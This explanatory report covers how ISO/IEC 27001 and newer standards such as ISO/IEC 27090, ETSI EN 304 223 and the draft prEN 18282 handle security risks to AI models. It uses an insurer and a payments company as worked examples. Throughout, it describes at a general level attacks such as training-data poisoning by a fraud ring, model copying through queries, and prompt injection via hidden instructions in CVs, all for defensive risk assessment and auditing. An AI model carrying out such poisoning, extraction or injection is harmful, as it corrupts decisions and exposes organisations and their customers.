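Suppose the payments company discovers a ring in week 30 and links it to 130 accounts. According to its records, these accounts filed 240 false disputes, which entered the training data from week 14 to week 20. Only seven training sets contain them, but if each tuning starts from the previous version, all 17 versions from week 14 to week 30 are suspect, and the last clean version is from week 13.

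To find out whether the disputes caused the extra false alarms, the company can start again from week 13, repeat the later tunings without the 240 disputes, and compare the result with the live version on its trusted test set. If the false alarms drop, the disputes were probably the cause. The company can then use the output log to find honest customers whose payments it blocked.

An insider who can edit both the data and its history can hide the attack, so someone outside the data team should control these records. The company also has to decide how long to keep them. If it deletes the training data after three months, it can't repeat the tunings in week 30, but longer storage exposes more customers in a data leak.

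Someone must have the authority to act on what investigators find. Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who may pause fine-tuning or disable an application. Otherwise the weekly fine-tuning might train the classifier on the ring's disputes again while managers discuss whether to stop it.

### What a certificate attests

Some organisations hire an independent certification body to audit their ISMS. Certification is optional unless a law, contract or other scheme requires it. In stage 1, auditors review the documents, including the Statement of Applicability, and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they look for evidence that the ISMS is operating. People who did not carry out the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Auditors normally return every year, and the organisation needs a full recertification audit about every three years.

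The certificate confirms only that the management system within its stated scope conforms to the standard. A model may still be vulnerable to poisoning, extraction or other attacks, because risk owners may have accepted a high residual risk and auditors check only a sample of the applicable controls. If they chose 25 of 70 controls at random, they would have about a 36% chance of examining any particular one. In practice they can select the controls that seem most important, but they might still read the approval records for only a few of the payments company's 52 versions a year.

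EY CertifyPoint (2026), a certification body, makes a similar point on a quality-management certificate for Google's cloud business. It cites the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" and gives no assurance about the organisation's performance. The certificate is for a different standard, but ISO/IEC 27001 audits also rely on samples.

To understand a certificate, a customer also needs the other documents it refers to. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google applied only to the assets, services and locations in its scoping section, and to a Statement of Applicability with a particular date. The certificate expired in May 2024, so it shows how such a scope works but not what Google's current certificates cover.

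### Which AI developers hold certificates

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all report ISO/IEC 27001 certification for at least some services, but some describe the scope in more detail than others.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states that the certified management system supports its API (which lets other companies' software use its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The announcement on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names the same three services. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, also includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and Codex, its assistant for work and code. None of these scope descriptions includes the consumer version of ChatGPT. A customer who needs to know whether a particular product is covered should check the certificate itself. The portal also lists a Statement of Applicability among its documents.

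Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001:2022 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, but the list doesn't define the certificate's scope. Anthropic refers customers to its portal for copies of the documents. Google Cloud's July 2026 list appears to include Gemini Enterprise and Generative AI on Vertex AI, a service for developers, in the scope of its ISO programmes.

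The certification body Schellman has certified the management system supporting Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services on Microsoft's public and government clouds. The certificate covers the development, operations and infrastructure of these services, and refers to version 2024.01 of the Statement of Applicability.

These descriptions mostly name products. A customer can't tell from a product's name whether auditors looked at how the developer collected its training data or who labelled it. OpenAI and Anthropic also list ISO/IEC 42001, the separate standard for AI management systems, so a customer should check which certificate a supplier means when it claims to be "ISO certified".

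### How much confidence certification deserves

Gekker and colleagues write that many risks specific to AI, "such as distillation and training data poisoning", do not fit existing audit procedures. Auditors look for evidence that staff carried out a control. In the payments company, an auditor could find a signed approval for every weekly version, even though the data for each one included the ring's disputes. In a distillation campaign, the attacker's queries come from accounts that passed the provider's login checks.

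The agenda draws on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts. Participants ranked better auditing protocols seventh in importance among possible priorities. Subject experts wrote the individual chapters from their own knowledge, so the statement about audits is an informed judgement, not a measured result. Three authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for such bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also finds a lack of robust tools, metrics and standards for auditing AI.

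Practitioners have doubts about the audits themselves. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Participants described auditors who discussed ISO/IEC 27001 compliance with the client before writing their official findings, letting the company influence the report before any audit trail existed. Two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance, and two wanted certifications that could be validated with numbers. Employees also had an incentive to do the minimum or lie, because their bonuses could depend on certification.

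The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own professional networks, so it can't show how common these practices are. Talking to a client before the final report can be proper. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, as long as they can't unduly influence the conclusions. A written record of what changed after such a discussion would help readers distinguish factual corrections from changes made as a favour to the client.

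There is little evidence on whether certified organisations are more secure. Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues (2021), in *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard*, reviewed 96 books, chapters and articles published up to November 2020. About a quarter discussed the outcomes of certification, and about half of those, roughly 12 works, offered empirical evidence. Only three directly addressed the standard's impact. The review predates the 2022 edition of the standard. The lack of studies doesn't show that certification has no effect. If a study did find fewer incidents at certified firms, the reason might be that careful firms are more likely to seek certification. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues were still calling for research on whether organisations that do well in security assessments have fewer incidents.

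Certification still has practical advantages. The insurer can't inspect every supplier itself, but one audit can give many customers some evidence from an outsider who has seen confidential records. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries. McCormack and colleagues cite research on banks that found benefits from ISO/IEC 27001, including better risk management and incident response, and more awareness of security among staff. But they also cite another study in which pressure to stay compliant led some employees to bypass security measures.

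The ordinary controls that auditors know best also protect models. An attacker who steals the parameter file from a badly configured server doesn't need to copy the model by querying it. An annual audit gives the developer a reason to keep its access lists and backups in order.

An organisation can make the audit more relevant to its models by adding controls to the Statement of Applicability, since the audit covers those too. If the insurer lists its daily limit on brokers' queries there, the auditors may ask for evidence that the limit works, but they can't examine a limit that appears only in an engineer's notes.

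## Where is ISO/IEC 27001 silent, and what fills the gaps?

ISO/IEC 27001's requirements are generic. The standard has no clause on laptops or burglary, so its lack of a clause on machine-learning models is, on its own, weak evidence of a gap.

ISO/IEC 27001 has a real omission if an organisation with competent staff could follow every clause carefully without ever having to consider a particular risk. If following the clauses would bring that risk into the organisation's register, the standard is deliberately general and has only left the details open.

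### What the generic clauses already reach

ISO/IEC 27001 does not list attacks on models. Clause 6.1.2 arguably covers them anyway, because it applies to any risk to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, including risks discovered after the 2022 edition was published. Clause 7.2 also requires competent people, so an insurer whose assessors know nothing about machine learning has to train them or find someone who knows the subject.

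A fixed list of attacks would have aged badly, since the 2022 edition could hardly have included the attacks on AI agents' memory that MITRE added to its catalogue in 2025. But Annex A helps an assessor less with models than with ordinary systems. Although it lists controls, reading it also brings threats to mind. The entries on suppliers, for example, prompt an assessor to think about what a supplier could do wrong. No entry prompts the same thought about a broker copying a model with 21 queries. ISO/IEC notes that Annex A is not exhaustive, so assessors know to look further, but the note doesn't tell them where.

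Other standards in the ISO/IEC 27000 family add detail for particular fields. The 2026 overview, ISO/IEC 27000, has headings for sets of controls for telecommunications, cloud services and energy utilities, but no such heading for AI.

ISO/IEC 27001 also sets no level of robustness, because it leaves such levels to the organisation's own criteria for every technology. One insurer could accept a model that wrongly pays 2% of manipulated claims, another could accept 40%, and both could conform. Clause 6.2 requires security objectives that are measurable where practicable, so an insurer can set a level itself, and a law or contract can impose one through clause 4.2.

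It's hard to see how a generic standard could set a useful robustness threshold, because a percentage means nothing without the attack, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts. The most robust small-image classifier in Bunzel's comparison still misclassified about a quarter of attacked images. A general requirement of 90% accuracy under attack would therefore have excluded every model in that test, yet a payments company might find 90% far too low.

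### Harm to outsiders, and errors nobody intended

Suppose a stranger gets the insurer's chatbot to write 500 convincing scam letters, and the recipients lose $200,000 in total. The insurer pays perhaps $40 for the extra use. Its files are still confidential, its records are accurate and the chatbot is working, so Clause 6.1.2 doesn't require an entry for the letters in the risk assessment.

Clauses 4.2 and 6.1.1 do not go far enough to fill this gap. Clause 4.2 requires the organisation to determine its interested parties and their relevant requirements, but the organisation decides which of those requirements it will address through the ISMS, and the recipients of the letters have no contract with the insurer. Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to plan for risks so as to "prevent, or reduce, undesired effects". Because the clause concerns planning for the ISMS, "undesired effects" most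 naturally means effects on how well the ISMS works. Even if the insurer voluntarily enters the letters in its register, the standard gives no method for weighing $200,000 of other people's money against $40 of its own.

The insurer's second scale, for harm to people, applies only to risks that involve a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an attacker recovers diagnoses from the model, confidentiality is lost, and the insurer can rate the harm to policyholders. The scam letters involve no such loss, so the insurer never rates the harm they do. This omission matters to anyone who wants the ISMS to cover AI risk as a whole. One can still defend the boundary, because a standard that covered every harm a product might cause would no longer be about information security.

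It is less clear whether the standard covers wrong outputs that no attacker caused. Clause 6.1.2 doesn't mention attackers, and a clerk can damage a record's integrity by mistyping a figure. If an inaccurate output counts as a loss of integrity, which stretches the term, then the clause covers a model's ordinary mistakes.

That reading covers accidents to data well. A labelling contractor might swap "honest" and "fraudulent" on 2,000 old claims by mistake, with much the same effect as a bribed annotator. It works less well for poor or unfair decisions. If the insurer's investigators used to be harsher on claims from one district, a model trained on their decisions will also treat the district unfairly, and comparing its outputs with the records will reveal no error. Security staff have no particular skill in looking for this kind of unfairness, so the insurer needs a different process for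 it.

### A list of attacks from ISO/IEC

ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, covers security threats and compromises specific to AI systems, and how to detect and mitigate them throughout a system's life (ISO/IEC, 2026). It "aims to provide information", so it is guidance, and an organisation can't fail an ISO/IEC 27001 audit merely for not using it.

Clause 5 of ISO/IEC 27090 discusses applying information security to AI, clause 6 the types of compromise, and clause 7 the mitigations. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen attacks, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. That is enough detail to list an attack in a risk register, but hardly enough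 to rate its risk.

Clause 7 also covers how mitigations interact with threats and with one another, which matters for controls that depend on each other, such as the insurer's query limit and hidden probabilities. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 maps attacks to assets and life cycle stages, which suits an assessor who starts from an inventory. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

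The new standard therefore largely fills the gap left by the missing list, and it may also change what an auditor expects. Before October 2026, an assessor could plausibly call membership inference a research topic, but that is harder to defend when a standard in the same family has a page on it.

ISO27001security's most important criticism is that the standard mainly covers deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely disregards insiders and accidents, such as bugs and design flaws. The scope did narrow before publication. The draft described by ISO/IEC (2025) covered "security threats and failures", and the published scope replaces "failures" with "compromises".

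The criticism about accidents is fair. Suppose the insurer expects a bribed annotator once in 20 years and an accidental swap of labels once in three years (both figures are invented). An assessor who works only from a list of attacks would record 0.05 events a year instead of about 0.38, which is nearly eight times as high. With that underestimate, a trusted test set might look too expensive when it isn't. Leaving out power failures is easier to defend, since ISO/IEC 27001 already covers them and they aren't specific to AI.

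The objection about insiders is only partly right. A page on poisoning is useful whether the person who alters the labels is a stranger or an employee, but the defences differ because an insider may also be able to alter the records that would reveal the attack.

ISO27001security also notes that the standard emphasizes detecting attacks. Some controls work without detection. For example, hiding the model's probabilities hinders a broker whether or not anyone has noticed the queries. Finally, the standard addresses threats that concern the owner of an AI system, so it does not cover misuse of a system against other people, such as the scam letters.

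### Requirements from design to disposal

EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), contains requirements. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

It has 13 principles in five phases: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of a system's life. Each principle has numbered provisions, mostly addressed to developers, system operators, or the "data custodians" who control permissions and the integrity of data. The insurer is both a developer and an operator because it tunes its claims model and then uses it. In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

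| Provision | What it covers | Wording | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Designing systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | Shall | The claims model and the chatbot |
| 5.1.3-1 | Including poisoning, inversion and membership inference in threat modelling | Should | Entries in the risk register |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Being able to restore a known good state | Should | Old versions of data and models |
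| 5.2.1-4.1 | Checking and cleaning data, again whenever feedback leads to a revised model | Shall | Settled claims before each retraining |
| 5.2.2-2 | Controls against attacks through an interface offered to outsiders, such as rate limits | Shall | The brokers' query tool |
| 5.2.3-3 | Repeating evaluations of released models before using them | Shall | The downloaded base model |
| 5.2.4-2 | Documenting where public training data came from | Shall | Mostly a matter for the base model's publisher |

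Several of these ETSI provisions go well beyond Annex A. A firm that conforms to ISO/IEC 27001 can train on unchecked feedback if its risk owner accepts the risk, whereas provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires some check each time it trains on feedback. For public data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a URL, and the time of collection, because developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

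The ETSI standard gives less guidance on how robust a system must be. No one can meet provision 5.1.2-2 if "withstand" means resisting every attack, and ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators choose controls based on considerations that include cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", which is close to the freedom ISO/IEC 27001 gives. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions, so the practical meaning of "withstand" may depend on how assessors apply that guidance.

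The standard covers accidents better than ISO/IEC 27090 does, because 5.1.2-2 includes unexpected inputs and failures that need no attacker. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the operators, who must tell the users. The standard recommends support during and after a security incident for people affected by a system they don't use, but it has no rule for weighing their losses beforehand.

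The OWASP AI Exchange contributed to ISO/IEC 27090 and reports contributing another 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. ETSI also lists it as a reference under ten of its 13 principles. An organisation that finds the same control in several of these documents therefore shouldn't count each as independent support for it.

### Risks that need no attacker

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk in general. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists its contents in *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. Security is one of eleven objectives for an organisation to consider. The others include fairness, safety, privacy, robustness, environmental impact and the quality of training data. The sources of risk include a complex environment, a high level of automation and hardware problems, none of which requires an attacker.

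With this guidance, the insurer could record the unfair treatment of one district under fairness and the scam letters under safety. It could also follow familiar steps, because ISO/IEC 23894 is meant for use with ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC notes that the process in ISO/IEC 27001 aligns with ISO 31000 too. The insurer could therefore use its scales for likelihood and harm in both kinds of risk assessment, with some adjustment.

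The guidance prompts the insurer to consider fairness but can't supply a threshold, so the insurer still has to decide how large a difference between districts it will tolerate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, which are sets of policies, roles and processes for AI, comparable to an ISMS for information. In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) assigns such a system the parts of trustworthy AI that go beyond security, including transparency, ethical standards, and data quality and relevance. Pötsch also says that ISO/IEC 42001 provides a foundation for the risk and quality management that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but doesn't cover everything in the Act.

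Like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show a customer how well a particular model resists attack.

### Article 15 and a test for the model

The EU AI Act sets requirements for the product itself. Article 15(5) covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. Software that scores job applicants' CVs would probably qualify. The article requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

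*prEN 18282*, a draft from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is meant to support that article. It applies to high-risk systems, but other organisations can use it. Clause 10 covers data poisoning, poisoned models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws, and gives measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. Anyone mapping these measures to a Statement of Applicability should allow for the draft's narrower use of "control", which means a measure that limits the consequences of an attack.

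The draft comes closest to filling the gap on robustness. Its Clause 11 covers acceptance criteria, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and loss of confidentiality. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. For a CV-scoring system, a useful criterion might be that hidden instructions change the ranking in no more than 5 of 500 attempts by a tester who knows how the filter works. This example is invented, but unlike a bare percentage, it specifies the attack, what counts as success, the number of attempts and the tester's knowledge.

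It is uncertain how firm the criteria will be. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that it does not guarantee protection against every attack. If providers choose their own pass marks, customers will be little better off than with an ISMS certificate, although the documentation should at least show what was tested.

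Two definitions make the draft easier to apply to models than ISO/IEC 27001. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets, so an attack that leaves every file intact can still count as one. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its introduction names harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the losses don't have to be the provider's own.

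The draft covers resilience against "unauthorized third parties", a term that doesn't fit a broker with a valid account well and fits an employee even less. It excludes conventional cybersecurity, so other standards cover the theft of model parameters from a badly configured server. Ordinary errors and unfair decisions are also outside its scope.

None of this is binding yet. In mid-2026 the draft was not yet a harmonised standard. It was at the enquiry stage, when national members comment, and publication was planned for January 2027. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

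The European Union has also postponed the legal duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before that date. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Slow progress on standards was a main reason for the delay. When the European Commission proposed the delay, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. If prEN 18282 is published in January 2027 as planned, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than eleven months to apply it.

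### Extend the ISMS, add a second system, or regulate the product

People who agree on the gaps still disagree about where to address them. One proposal is to extend the ISMS. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a framework in 2023 that adds AI-specific elements to existing security controls. Pötsch applies it to IT-Grundschutz, a detailed catalogue of security modules from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) that is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001.

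Pötsch took common uses of AI, worked out what infrastructure and data each needs, and tried to describe them with the existing modules. Those on backups, cloud use and outsourcing fitted. For the rest he proposes four new modules:

- AI cyber governance, covering the secure use of AI services, compliance and monitoring
- data, including its protection, origin and use
- the AI model, including the risk of manipulation
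- the AI platform, covering secure setup and operation.

He would extend the ISMS and leave the wider aims of trustworthy AI to a separate management system under a new German standard, BSI 200-5, modelled on ISO/IEC 42001. He argues that the ISO standards don't clearly define the boundary between the two systems and that his modules are the first to do so. The paper reports no trial of the modules in an organisation, and the boundary is less clear than he suggests. For example, his module on models includes environmental impact, which has nothing to do with information security.

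An unclear boundary between the two management systems can cause damage. Suppose the payments company's false alarms rise by 5% a week. The team responsible for AI quality sees accuracy decline and retrains on the newest data, which is a normal remedy. If a fraud ring's false disputes caused the rise, retraining trains the classifier on more of them. The two systems can work side by side only if each team has to consult the other before acting on such a signal. ISO/IEC management standards make this easier because they share a structure, so an organisation can run one system that meets several of them.

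The AI Act regulates products, which raises the question of whether providers must also take organisational measures. Pötsch cites researchers who found that Article 15(5) leaves this open, and others who believe that providers need both organisational and technical measures, with ISO/IEC 27001 as the foundation. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard leans towards technical measures and puts both the ISMS and the AI management system in an informative annex of recommended controls. If the final text keeps this, a provider could conform without either system but would still have to document its threats, risks and tests.

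Five events show how differently the three arrangements work:

| Event | ISMS with added AI controls | AI management system | Product requirements in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker copies the model by querying it | An entry under confidentiality | Probably left to the ISMS | Confidentiality tests may show how easy copying is |
| A thief takes the parameters from a server | Ordinary security controls apply | Probably left to the ISMS | Outside the scope |
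| A contractor swaps labels by mistake | An entry under integrity, if assessors think beyond attackers | A data-quality problem | Tests may reveal the effect, but the draft concerns attacks |
| The model treats one district unfairly | No clear place | A fairness problem | Left to other standards |
| A stranger has the chatbot write scam letters | No entry required | A safety problem | Relevant if the stranger used prompt injection |

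For attacks, extending the ISMS is the most sensible of the three options. A stolen parameter file and a model copied by queries lead to the same frauds, so one risk register should hold both. A product standard that excludes the server would separate them. Unfair decisions and harm to strangers need people with other skills and a process that doesn't start from lost information. Product requirements make the most sense where the buyer has no access to the supplier's register. An employer who buys CV-scoring software learns more from a documented test against hidden instructions than from either kind of management certificate, provided the supplier repeats the test when it changes the model.
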